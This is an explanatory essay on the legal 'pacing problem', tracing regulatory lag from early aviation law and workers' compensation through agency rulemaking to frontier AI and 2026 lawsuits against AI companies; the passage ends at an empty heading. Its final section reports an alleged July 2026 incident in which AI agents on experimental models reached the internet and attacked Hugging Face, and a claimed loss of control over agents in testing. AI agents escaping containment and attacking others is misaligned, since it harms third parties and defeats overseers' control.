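# The pacing problem: how far law lags behind new technology, and what this means for frontier AI

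## What the pacing problem is and how a lag is counted

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and the institutions meant to govern it. The phrase comes from Arizona State University, where an ethics centre funded a "Pacing Project" among lawyers, engineers and ethicists. The project led to the book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), which collected chapters on nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics and computing, and on ways to govern them faster. Marchant and colleagues hold that science and technology have sped up in recent decades while legal and ethical oversight has slowed down. Marchant, a law professor, finds this slowdown in legislatures, agencies and courts.

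A country's law can be behind in two ways. It may have no rule about a new technology, or it may have an old rule that no longer fits. Andrew Askland, who wrote the introduction to Marchant and colleagues' volume, uses privacy rules as an example of the misfit. Officials draft them around current data practices, and when the practices change, the wording no longer covers them. Lawyers call this regulatory disconnection. The worry about ageing statutes is older than the phrase "pacing problem". Askland traces it to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who proposed in 1982 that judges should be able to update them. Missing rules are much easier to time than misfits, because a first statute has a date, while an old one usually stops fitting gradually and nobody records when.

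People now raise the same worry about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing, programming and translating. Each major release changes which models count as frontier, so a model may be at the frontier while officials draft a rule and well behind it by the time the rule applies. Frontier AI therefore has no single date of invention, and anyone measuring the law's lag has to pick a particular model or event to count from.

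### Lag, delay, and law that binds or does not

Regulatory lag is the time between a technology becoming usable, or causing a recognised problem, and a legal response to it. Regulatory delay is the time a technology that is ready for use must wait for legal permission. New medicines are a familiar example of delay, because their makers cannot sell them until a regulator approves them. Most software is subject to lag, because developers can release it without permission and lawmakers may respond only afterwards. People who complain about "slow law" often mix up the two, although wanting rules sooner is different from wanting permission sooner. A licensing system that ends a lag can also start a delay, since every later product then has to wait for a licence.

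The length of a lag also depends on what counts as a legal response. Hard law consists of binding rules that a state can enforce with fines or prison. Soft law consists of non-binding codes, standards, guidelines and pledges. An industry can often write a code well before a parliament passes a statute, so counting soft law usually shortens the lag. How much the shorter lag means depends on the code. Brian Rappert, in his chapter for Marchant and colleagues, found that codes of conduct for scientists had mostly written down what practitioners already did, though he saw some value in the discussions that produced them.

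### Naming the two ends

Measuring a lag requires a dated start event and a dated end event. Writers on the subject use at least four kinds of start. Invention is often the easiest to date, but it can come decades before the technology affects the public. First sale is closer to the point where the public has something at stake. Mass use is closer still, but it needs a threshold, such as a million users or a tenth of households, and the choice of threshold can move the date by years. The first recognised harm is arguably the fairest start, since lawmakers can hardly be expected to address a problem nobody has noticed. It is also the hardest to date, because victims, experts and legislators tend to recognise a harm at different times.

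The lag could end when a government proposes a law, when a legislature adopts it, when its duties begin to apply, or when an authority first enforces it. Years can pass between adoption and application. With four possible starts and four possible ends, one statute has sixteen possible lags, even before anyone decides whether a town's or a province's rule should count.

### Early aviation, counted several ways

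The Wright brothers made their first powered flight on 17 December 1903. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act, the first federal statute to regulate civil flying in the United States, on 20 May 1926. Subtracting 1903 from 1926 gives a lag of 23 years, but the time between the two dates is 22 years and five months.

The lag could instead be counted from the first scheduled passenger service, since an airline is a more natural thing to regulate than an experimental flight. Provenzo's *St. Petersburg-Tampa Airboat Line* (1979) dates that service to 1 January 1914, when a flying-boat line opened between the two Florida cities. This shortens the lag to about twelve and a half years. But the line closed after three months, which makes it a weak marker for the start of commercial flight. RealClearHistory's *FAA Chronological History, From 1926-96* (2020) lists Western Air Express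 as one of the first American airlines with regular passenger flights, from Los Angeles to Salt Lake City via Las Vegas. Those flights began on 23 May 1926, three days after the Act, so counting from them gives no lag.

Counting the lag from when the harm was recognised gives another answer. After the First World War, travelling "gypsy" pilots, or barnstormers, bought surplus military aircraft for a few hundred dollars and sold rides wherever they could land. TIME's *Dangerous Gypsies* reported the industry's own figures for 1922. About 1,200 civilian aeroplanes were flying, half of them operated by established companies, which had 12 accidents and 7 people injured. The gypsy pilots had 122 accidents and 100 people injured. If they flew the other half of the fleet, they had roughly one accident for every five aircraft, compared with one for every fifty among the companies. Counted from the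 end of 1922, the lag to Coolidge's signature was three years and five months. This is a minimum, since some people had seen the danger earlier; the magazine described action by Congress as "long urged and indefinitely delayed".

The length of a lag also depends on which event is counted as its end. In the *Air Commerce Act* (1926), the U.S. Congress told the Secretary of Commerce to set up registration and the other controls by regulation, rather than licensing pilots itself. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (2012), William MacCracken, the first head of the new Aeronautics Branch, issued those regulations on 31 December 1926. They required licences for aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce and for the pilots who flew them, with a $500 fine for failing to apply. MacCracken received Pilot License No. 1 on 6 April 1927.

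The table gives the lag for each pair of events, to the nearest month.

| Start event | Act signed, 20 May 1926 | First regulations, 31 December 1926 | First pilot licence, 6 April 1927 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First powered flight, 17 December 1903 | 22 years 5 months | 23 years | 23 years 4 months |
| First scheduled passenger service, 1 January 1914 | 12 years 5 months | 13 years | 13 years 3 months |
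| Industry's accident figures, end of 1922 | 3 years 5 months | 4 years | 4 years 3 months |
| Western Air Express passenger flights, 23 May 1926 | minus 3 days | 7 months | 10 months |

All of these figures leave out state and local law. Smithsonian magazine's *The First U.S. Air Law Was In a Town Without Airplanes* describes a 1908 ordinance in Kissimmee, Florida, which banned low flying over the streets on penalty of up to ninety days in the town jail. Connecticut began registering aircraft and licensing their operators under a statute of 8 June 1911, seven and a half years after the first flight and well before any American airline. The local history *Airborne Pioneers* calls this the world's first aviation law, but Britain's Aerial Navigation Act received royal assent six days earlier, on 2 June. TIME was also wrong, or at least careless, when it wrote that no state law offered the safeguards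 passengers had in other kinds of transport.

Federal aviation law came late mainly because Congress did not settle the matter; the formal steps took little of the time. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, recounts how several earlier bills failed. Advocates of states' rights feared a federal takeover, many politicians distrusted the aircraft makers after the war, and the industry could not agree on what to ask for. Then Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which first met in late September 1925 and reported little more than a month later. The Senate passed a bill in mid-December, and Coolidge signed the Act in May 1926, less than eight months after the board first met. The FAA notes that industry leaders had pressed for the statute because they thought aviation could not reach its commercial potential without one.

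### Britain and Soviet Russia

Other countries acted sooner, though again the size of the difference depends on how the lag is counted. The Air Commerce Act is usually compared with Britain's Air Navigation Act, which received royal assent on 23 December 1920, and a Soviet decree of 17 January 1921. Both came about 17 years after the Wrights' flight and more than five years before the American act.

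1920 is too late a date for Britain. In the 1911 Act, Parliament gave ministers the power to close airspace, less than two years after Louis Blériot flew across the Channel. Detailed rules followed on 30 April 1919. *Air Navigation Regulations, 1919* (1919), published in The London Gazette and signed by Winston Churchill, required registered aircraft, licensed crews and a certificate of airworthiness for every passenger aircraft. A licensed inspector other than the pilot had to examine the aircraft on each day it carried passengers. Offenders faced up to six months in prison, a £200 fine, or both. These rules were hard law, and they came 15 years and four months after the first powered flight.

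The law also came before the airlines. According to the chronology in the RAF Museum's *British Civil Aviation in 1919*, the regulations restored civil flying after the war from 1 May. The first domestic airline service began on 24 May, and a daily service from London to Paris began on 25 August. Counted from the first British airline service, the lag is therefore minus 24 days. A firm like the North Sea Aerial Navigation Company, which formed on 23 April to carry passengers in converted bombers, had only a short wait for the regulations.

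The Soviet decree was further ahead of its industry. Russia's Presidential Library, in *The first legislative act in the field of the Russian air law signed*, explains that the government wanted general flight rules because it was planning to develop civil aviation. Before the revolution, Russia had only instructions about restricted areas and border crossings. The decree took effect on 1 March 1921, and officials approved a three-year plan for air routes in October 1923. A state that intends to build an industry itself can write the rules first, while a legislature that wants to do the same for private inventors has to guess what they will make.

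The United States looks late on most of these counts, and Downs describes it in 1925 as one of the few nations without a national policy on civil aviation. But of the two lags, five years behind Britain and 23 years behind the Wright brothers, only the first is good evidence of how fast a legislature could have acted.

### From proposal to binding rule

MacCracken wrote his regulations in about seven months, two decades before the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 set out the general steps that US agencies now follow. The usual process, notice-and-comment rulemaking, starts from a statute, because an agency can make only the rules that Congress has authorized. The agency drafts a rule and publishes it with its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. Anyone may then comment, commonly for 30 to 60 days. The agency has to consider the comments and respond to the significant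 ones, and if it changes the draft beyond what readers could have foreseen, it may have to publish a new draft and take comments again. White House staff review the most important rules before the proposal and again before the final version. Most final rules cannot take effect until at least 30 days after publication. People affected by a rule can challenge it in court, and judges can set it aside if the agency exceeded its powers or gave poor reasons. A lag counted only up to the statute leaves out the time taken by rulemaking and any court challenge.

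The European Union makes most of its statutes through the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a text, and the directly elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers must both approve the same wording. The EU treaties set no deadline for this first reading. If the two disagree, each has three months for a second reading, which can be extended to four. A conciliation committee then has six weeks, or eight with an extension, to find a joint text. Few laws now go that far. Negotiators from the three institutions usually agree on a text in closed meetings called trilogues, mostly during the first reading, when no deadline applies. The EU then publishes the law in its Official Journal. The law enters into force on the date it specifies or, if it specifies none, on the twentieth day after publication, but its duties may apply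 only months or years later, often in stages. A regulation binds people in every member state directly, whereas a directive requires each state to pass its own rules, so the lag for a single directive can end on a different date in each of the 27 countries.

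## Why legal scholars expect law to fall behind technology

The expectation that law will trail technology goes back at least to 1922, when the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that the parts of a society change at different speeds. He distinguished "material culture", the things people make and use, such as machines, houses and raw materials, from "adaptive culture", the customs, institutions and laws through which people adjust to those things. Ogburn thought that in modern times most large changes begin in material culture, partly because each invention adds to the stock from which people make the next. He called the delay before adaptive culture adjusts a "cultural lag".

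Ogburn's main test concerned workmen's compensation laws, which pay injured workers more or less automatically. Without such a law, workers had to sue their employers for negligence. This had worked well enough on farms and in small workshops, where accidents were few. From the late 1830s, however, judges in England and America let employers defeat these suits by showing that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job or had been careless, or that a fellow worker was to blame. No American state had a general compensation act in force before 1910, and 22 had one by 1915, so Ogburn put the end of the lag at about 1915.

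The start of the lag was harder to date because nobody had counted early accidents. Ogburn took the 3.5 million men who worked in industry, transport and trade in 1870 and applied the death rate of the 1910s, roughly one in a thousand a year. This gave an estimate of 3,500 deaths that year, which he thought was ample reason for a law. He placed the start between 1850 and 1870 and put the lag at about half a century, though his dates allow for 45 to 65 years.

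Ogburn's estimate of the lag depends on his opinion of when legislators should have acted, although the date they did act is on record. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts that critics attacked the idea of cultural lag as subjective, but it stayed popular because it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure something. A comparison between countries is more reliable. Germany and Austria passed workers' compensation acts in the 1880s, some thirty years before most American states, which suggests that the timing did not depend on the machines alone.

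Ogburn attributed the delay partly to legislative schedules, since most state legislatures met only every second year, and often briefly. But he also pointed out that injured workers felt the need for the law, while society as a whole had to pass it and wealthier people expected to bear much of the cost of such reforms. Disputes over who pays can last for decades, even when the technology is simple.

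### Too early to know, too late to change

Ogburn mostly wrote as if legislators could see what a new technology required but were slow to provide it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that they often cannot see it in time. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young enough to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

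Lawmakers normally know little about a technology's effects early on, even if no one has been negligent. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects show only once people have deployed it widely and built it into economic life. This delay also makes the technology hard to regulate later. By then, companies have invested in it and customers have arranged their lives around it, so a rule that would once have changed a design now threatens jobs and habits.

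Collingridge's argument would apply even to a parliament that could pass a statute in an afternoon, because it would still have to choose between acting on poor information and acting against entrenched interests. The argument also applies to slow technology, although speed probably makes the choice harder. If a product reaches most households in two years instead of twenty, officials have less time between the first good evidence of harm and the point at which change becomes expensive.

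Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, question the dilemma's three underlying assumptions, which concern timing, knowledge and power. The assumption about knowledge seems the weakest. Genus and Stirling note that regulators can avoid big mistakes by learning from similar decisions about earlier technologies, even when they know little about the new one. Collingridge himself did not think control was hopeless, and he devoted much of his work to keeping technologies correctable.

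### Is technology accelerating?

Marchant adds to these older arguments his two trends, that technology is speeding up and that legal institutions are slowing down. Either could be true without the other, and he gives evidence for each in his chapter of the 2011 volume.

As evidence of acceleration, Marchant collects growth figures from many fields. Over 250 years, the number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years and the number of "important discoveries" about every 20. Gordon Moore, who went on to co-found Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every 12 months, and later revised this to 18 to 24 months. The number of internet hosts rose from 213 in 1981 to more than 541 million in 2008. The cost of sequencing DNA fell by a factor of 100,000 in about a decade.

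Most of these figures show fast growth at a steady rate. A quantity that doubles every 15 years grows by just under 5 per cent a year, and if it has done so for 250 years, lawmakers in 1800 faced the same percentage growth as lawmakers in 2000. Patent applications come closer to showing acceleration. They grew by 1.99 per cent a year worldwide between 1883 and 1959, and by 4.7 per cent a year between 1995 and 2005. Marchant also cites growth of 7 per cent between 2004 and 2005, but a single year is a poor comparison with a 76-year average.

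The choice of what to count also makes a large difference to the measured pace of science. By Marchant's figures, the number of journals grows sixteenfold in sixty years, while the number of important discoveries grows eightfold. Because the number of discoveries per journal halves every sixty years, counting journals would overstate the pace of science by a growing margin.

Even a perfect count of discoveries would not measure the need for new law. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses points out that most technical developments require no change in the law. Killing someone is murder whether the weapon is a bare hand or a newly invented device, and the latest model of car is subject to the ordinary rules. Her *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) adds the example of the electric can opener, which saves time but needs no new law. It also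 retells a joke by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes about a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns.

Bennett Moses argues that technologies cause legal trouble when they let people do something new. Nobody in this debate seems to have counted such technologies over time, and Marchant's figures are only a rough substitute. The figures may still be useful, because Bennett Moses accepts that many small improvements can add up to social and economic changes that call for reform. A 100,000-fold fall in the price of DNA sequencing, for example, can turn a laboratory procedure into something that employers and insurers might ask for.

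Marchant also quotes more than a dozen statements by specialists and official bodies that law has fallen behind in nanotechnology, the life sciences or computing. These statements show that the worry is common, but they are little evidence of whether the gap is growing, since Bennett Moses found the same complaint in texts about railways.

### Are legislatures and courts slowing down?

Marchant writes that Congress can handle only a few of the issues before it and is likely to act when a crisis makes one of them urgent. It may then leave the statute unchanged for decades. For example, the Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon had reason to think that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts held that only Congress could change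 the rule, and Congress did not do so until 1996.

Marchant's example of a statute that did not allow for change is less convincing. In 1990 Congress set increasingly strict duties for states with polluted air and tied them to the ozone standard of the day, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same body of law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review that standard every five years. When the EPA revised it in 1997, the scale of duties no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed. Marchant calls this a textbook case of law based on a static view of the world, but the problem arose because Congress had not planned for a revision that it had itself provided for, not because of new technology.

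Courts follow precedents that may be centuries old, and a single case can take years. In 2001, the appeals court in the American government's antitrust case against Microsoft was judging conduct from six years earlier, and remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

Most of this is evidence that legislatures and courts are slow, but Marchant's premise is that they are getting slower. Judges also followed precedent in 1850, and Ogburn was already blaming part-time legislatures in 1922. If the delay has stayed about the same, law would lag behind technology in every generation, but the lag wouldn't grow. The closest Marchant's chapter comes to showing a trend in Congress is that every federal environmental statute was overdue for renewal. He has better evidence that agencies have slowed, though he acknowledges that scholars dispute how much and why.

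### How rulemaking ossified

That evidence comes mainly from work on ossification, the slowing of agency rulemaking by added procedure, analysis and court review. Thomas McGarity, an administrative lawyer at the University of Texas, wrote the first thorough account, *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). He credits the term to E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA. McGarity argued that rulemaking had become so laden with procedures, analyses and outside review that it had lost much of its advantage over deciding matters case by case.

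The Administrative Procedure Act originally required only notice, a chance to comment, and a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. *Justice Denied* (McGarity, 2013), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes the requirements added later. Judges began to take a "hard look" at the technical grounds for a rule and expected a reasoned answer to every substantive comment. Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan ordered economic analyses of major rules, and Reagan's order greatly widened their scope. Congress required studies of the effects on small businesses and, from 1996, let courts check whether agencies had done them. A 1995 statute required a detailed cost-benefit analysis for rules that might cost state governments or the private sector more than $100 million.

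Together these additions give opponents of a rule a way to slow it down. A company can pay consultants to attack every detail of the agency's reasoning. The agency has to answer every attack, because a court might send the whole rule back over one it ignored, so its staff spend years preparing a rule for court. Some judges have complained about this too. In Senate testimony, Coglianese quotes an opinion in which Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote that the courts had turned rulemaking into "a laborious, seemingly never-ending process".

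McGarity's main example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which sets limits on dangerous substances at work. In its early years it issued standards for asbestos, vinyl chloride, benzene, cotton dust and other chemicals. Its output fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s and, by McGarity's account, stopped in 2001. The agency did not propose another significant health standard until August 2013, when it published a draft rule on silica dust that it expected to save nearly 700 lives a year. Procedure may not explain the whole gap, because an administration that wants few new rules will issue few under any procedure, and McGarity says the agency issued no health standard of any consequence under President George W. Bush.

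The courts' role in this change is clearer in the history of the American car-safety regulator. Congress created the agency in 1966 to force carmakers to adopt safer technology through rules. According to Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, it had largely given up rulemaking by the mid-1980s and was recalling defective vehicles instead. Judges had struck down its rules before they could take effect, but had readily upheld its recalls. Recalls address defects in cars already on the road, so the agency had moved from acting ahead of the technology to acting after it.

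The procedures that delay rules for new technologies can also keep outdated rules in force. An agency that has completed one long rulemaking has little reason to reopen the subject, and McGarity notes that the EPA rarely finished its five-year reviews of air standards unless someone sued. *Emerging Science, Adaptive Regulation, and the Problem of Rulemaking Ruts* (Blais and Wagner, 2008) finds that three decades of growth in scientific information had only a limited effect on American environmental law.

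McGarity limits his claim to "high stakes" rules, which start or greatly expand a programme, set a costly precedent, or otherwise have a lot at stake. He concedes that the process works reasonably well for routine decisions, such as the hundreds of pesticide limits that the EPA sets every year, and even for many rules with large economic effects. The first rules for an important new technology would often count as high stakes. But he also describes high-stakes rules as the ones that companies will spend heavily to fight, and anyone who selects rules because companies fought them will tend to find slow ones. Yackee and Yackee (2012) tested the idea against data in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, and noted that prominent scholars had widely accepted it without serious empirical testing.

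Agencies also get around the procedure by issuing guidance documents, setting policy through individual enforcement cases, or publishing "interim final" rules that take effect at once and may never become final. McGarity dislikes these shortcuts because they give the public little say.

### Four ways a new technology causes legal trouble

Marchant's two trends concern speed. Bennett Moses's *Recurring Dilemmas* distinguishes four kinds of problem that people may mean when they say the law has fallen behind.

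Technology sometimes creates a need for new rules. Railways killed and injured many of their workers, even after engineers had invented air brakes and automatic couplers. Of the 94,787 new freight cars in the United States in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes. Under the liability rules that Ogburn described, the railway companies had little incentive to pay for more. In 1893 Congress made the safety equipment compulsory and stopped companies without it from arguing that their workers had accepted the risk.

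New technology can also make it unclear how an existing rule applies. Before in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother. IVF allowed one woman to provide the egg and another to carry the pregnancy, so a previously clear rule that gave custody to "the mother" could now refer to either woman.

A rule may also cover too much or too little. American courts normally excluded written records as hearsay unless the author came to testify, but they made an exception for business records. One condition was that the record be the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computer systems overwrote their entries as they updated them, and the printout a company brought to court had usually been made for the trial. Reliable computer records therefore fell outside the exception until many judges changed the rule to admit them.

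Finally, a rule can become obsolete because the facts that justified it have changed. A California law of 1872 presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child, and it allowed no evidence to the contrary. At the time, there was rarely a better way to tell. Courts used blood tests in paternity cases from the 1930s, but California did not allow them to rebut this presumption until 1980.

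Only the railway example fits the usual picture, in which a technology exists before any statute covers it. In the other three, a rule already existed, and judges fixed the one about business records without help from a legislature. A researcher who counted the years from the first business computer to the first computer statute would miss that change.

Bennett Moses also gives a reason unrelated to speed for expecting trouble. A careful drafter who bans vehicles from a park can say in advance whether the ban covers bicycles and roller skates, but cannot provide for things that nobody has imagined. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that any sentence, however well written, may turn out to be vague when the world changes unexpectedly. If he was right, some old rules will fit new technologies badly even when they arrive slowly and the legislature works quickly.

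### Late rules and badly fitting rules

The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword discusses this problem in terms of "regulatory connection". *The Regulation of New Technologies in Professional Service Sectors* (Brownsword, 2019) lists this connection among the general challenges of regulating any new technology, along with making rules effective and acceptable. Regulatory disconnection, the failure of that connection, can affect a rule's wording or its purpose.

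Two of Bennett Moses's cases show the difference between a law's wording and its purpose. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act so that copyright owners would receive some payment when people made digital copies of music. Congress wrote the act around digital tape, the medium for digital copying at the time. People later did most of their copying over the internet, which the act's wording did not cover, although its purpose was still just as relevant. Before barbed wire, several American states had let cattle roam by allowing farmers to claim for damage only if they had put up a proper fence. Once barbed wire made fencing cheap, farmers could enclose large tracts of land, and the statutes no longer kept the range open even though their wording still applied.

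Lateness is the time between two dates, but disconnection, a poor fit between law and technology, can arise at any time, even after a law is passed promptly. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 while digital tape was still current, so counting years alone would make the act look like a success. Ogburn considered the workmen's compensation acts decades late, but judged them a fair fit for industrial accidents when they came.

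Writing rules sooner can therefore shorten the delay but make them less likely to last. If Collingridge was right about early ignorance, the people who write the first rules for a technology know the least about what it will become, so their wording is the most likely to go out of date. In *Regulatory connection II*, Brownsword and Goodwin (2012) discuss disconnection together with whether a set of rules can last. They begin with a House of Lords committee worried about the pace of nanotechnology in food.

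### What the argument predicts

If technology is speeding up and institutions are slowing down, lags should grow over time, but the two trends would affect them differently. Suppose a rule takes T years to make and the technology's capability doubles every d years. By the time the rule applies, capability has grown by a factor of 2^(T/d). If the rule takes four years and capability doubles every two, the factor is four. If capability doubles every year instead, the factor is sixteen, but the lag is still four years. If the rule takes six years and capability doubles every two, the factor is eight and the lag is two years longer. Lags that lengthen in calendar time are therefore evidence that institutions are slowing, or that lawmakers start later. Acceleration alone could leave the lags unchanged, even though the technology would improve more during each year of delay.

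If rulemaking has ossified, the slowdown should appear mainly in contested, high-stakes agency rules made since the 1970s, and much less in routine ones.

A less certain prediction is that faster technologies should also have longer lags, because a draft is more likely to go out of date before it is adopted, and officials then have to rewrite it. But a product that spreads quickly may also cause visible harm quickly, and legislators who would have ignored a slow problem may respond to a sudden one. Fast technologies could then have shorter lags, particularly if the lag is measured from the first recognised harm.

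Any test of these predictions has to measure every lag between the same start and end events and include technologies that still have no law. If a researcher in 2026 listed only technologies that already have a statute, the list would include one that appeared in 1990 and got its statute 25 years later, but not one that appeared in 2015 and will get its statute in 2040, after the same lag. The recent technologies on the list would all have short lags, so law would seem to be getting faster even if its speed had not changed.

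## The case that the lag is overstated or useful

Measuring the lag up to the first statute about a technology implies that no law applied to it before then. Many lawyers object, because fraud, theft and negligence are unlawful whatever tools people use. Others accept that the lag is real but think some of it is useful.

### The law of the horse

The best-known argument that existing law is enough comes from *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, a talk to a conference of internet lawyers by the federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook (1996). He recalled a dean of the University of Chicago's law school who was proud that it had no course in "The Law of the Horse". Courts hear many cases about horse sales, kicks, racing licences and vets, but a student who read every case about kicks would still not understand the law of injuries. Easterbrook thought the same of a special law for cyberspace.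 He wanted lawmakers to get the general rules of intellectual property right and then apply them to computer networks.

He also distrusted lawyers' forecasts, including his own. He said that what he knew about computers would be out of date in five years, if not five months. So his first recommendation was to do nothing, and his second was to "keep doing what you have been doing".

Easterbrook thought the existing rules were flawed. Courts still disagreed about whether researchers could photocopy journal articles, a question on which the Supreme Court had split four to four in 1975. If the law had not dealt with the photocopier, he asked, what chance did it have with computers? This is a fair reason for modesty, but the unsettled photocopying question is also an example of the pacing problem. He did ask for some new rules, such as property rights in internet domain names. At the time, names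 went to whoever claimed them first, and a satirist had already taken clinton96.org.

Lessig (1999) answered in *The Law of the Horse* that a general rule can depend on facts that a new technology removes. A ban on selling pornography to children mostly works in a shop, because a child cannot easily pass for an adult. On the web in the 1990s, requests from children and adults looked the same, so sellers could not tell when they were breaking the ban.

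Lessig, a law professor, explained this with four constraints on what people do: law, social norms, market prices and "architecture", meaning the physical or technical facts of a place. Online, the architecture is code. The other three constraints usually reinforce a legal rule, so the same rule can achieve much less when the code is different. Lessig's argument does not imply that every device needs its own statute, but it does mean that a lawyer who finds that an old rule covers a new technology still has to check whether the rule has its old effect.

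### Leaving new technology to the courts

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies Easterbrook's position to AI. He accepts that statutes and agency rules cannot keep pace with technology, and concludes that legislatures should mostly stop trying and let judges apply general law case by case.

Dickinson's best example is libel. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. Under American libel law, a defendant is liable for publishing a false and damaging statement with enough fault, usually at least negligence, no matter who or what composed the words. Dickinson cites an older case about a telephone directory that printed a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". On his reading, an AI company is liable if a defective design led to the libel, or if the company learned of the falsehood and kept publishing it.

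Accidents are harder. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that is not there, and nobody can trace the error to a particular decision by its makers. Dickinson says a court could leave the victim to claim on private insurance, hold the manufacturer liable without proof of fault, or presume the manufacturer was careless unless it proves otherwise. He declines to choose among these options. All of them are old, which supports his claim that courts need not start from nothing, but they differ on who pays. Until judges pick one, the manufacturer does not know what it owes, so the lag has moved from the legislature to the courts.

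Dickinson's main warning against special statutes has a similar weakness, because the example behind it also shows that judges can be slow to adapt the law. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to punish hackers, and ten years later extended it to practically every computer on the internet. The act forbade people to "exceed" their authorised access, which arguably made it a crime to check personal email at work against an employer's policy. Dickinson blames Congress for writing a law that fitted the computers of its day. But the federal appeals courts disagreed for years about what counted as exceeding access, and the Supreme Court did not settle on a narrow reading until 2021.

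He is more persuasive when he argues that early rules can look odd later. Many American states once barred anyone under 18 from operating a lift that moved faster than 200 feet per minute, a little over two miles an hour. But other lift statutes of the period required safety clutches and automatic doors, so the silly clauses are weak evidence that the statutes as a whole were a mistake.

### The 2026 actions against AI companies

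American officials tested the argument in practice in 2026, when they pursued AI companies under laws much older than chatbots. On 1 June, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (*Complaint*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC supports the use of existing law, writing that "No law has an AI exemption". According to its account of the case, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state wants the court to find that selling ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance, stop claims that the product is safe, and limit the collection of children's data.

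Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, accusing it of breaking consumer protection statutes by harming children and misleading adults about its safety testing (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

On the same day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, sent civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. The agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). It relied on its power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which Congress granted in 1938. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The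 FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

States responded to one serious AI incident within months. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Fifteen states publicly demanded answers on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and California sued on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

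The states made a public demand within about a month of the attack, and California sued about four months after it. Legislatures rarely move that fast. But Florida's suit came three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and a complaint is only an accusation, so OpenAI does not have to change anything until a court orders it to or it agrees to settle.

Existing law acted late in another sense, because the alleged harm came first in every case. By the time the eight states sued, the product had changed. Fortune notes that all of their allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the current version is any safer. Lawsuits also bind only the companies sued. In August, Meta settled claims by nearly every state over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram for $18 billion, but the safety measures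 it accepted did not apply to its competitors.

Under general law, a judge can order a company to change its future conduct. Some of the states suing OpenAI want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge who agreed would have to decide what counts as demonstrating alignment, which would amount to writing a licensing rule for one company with less technical help than an agency has.

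The July attack also fits consumer law awkwardly. Dickinson writes that the FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. Hugging Face was not a misled customer, and the models were not yet on sale. California argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure testing, and adds claims of unfair competition and public nuisance. The deception claim would be much weaker against a company that had made no promises about its tests, even if its agents had done the same damage.

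California's experience also shows that general law may give officials little information in advance. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. It also says that OpenAI had recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A reporting statute could have required the company to disclose such incidents as they happened.

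The officials who enforce general law do not seem to think it is enough. The week before the FTC sent its subpoenas, a federal task force that the agency's chair helps lead announced that AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately, Curi reported. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes how other states could copy Kentucky's use of consumer law, but it also reports that 36 attorneys general urged Congress in November 2025 not to suspend state AI laws. Although they may have been defending state powers in general, they wanted to keep the option of new statutes.

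### Technology as the wrong thing to regulate

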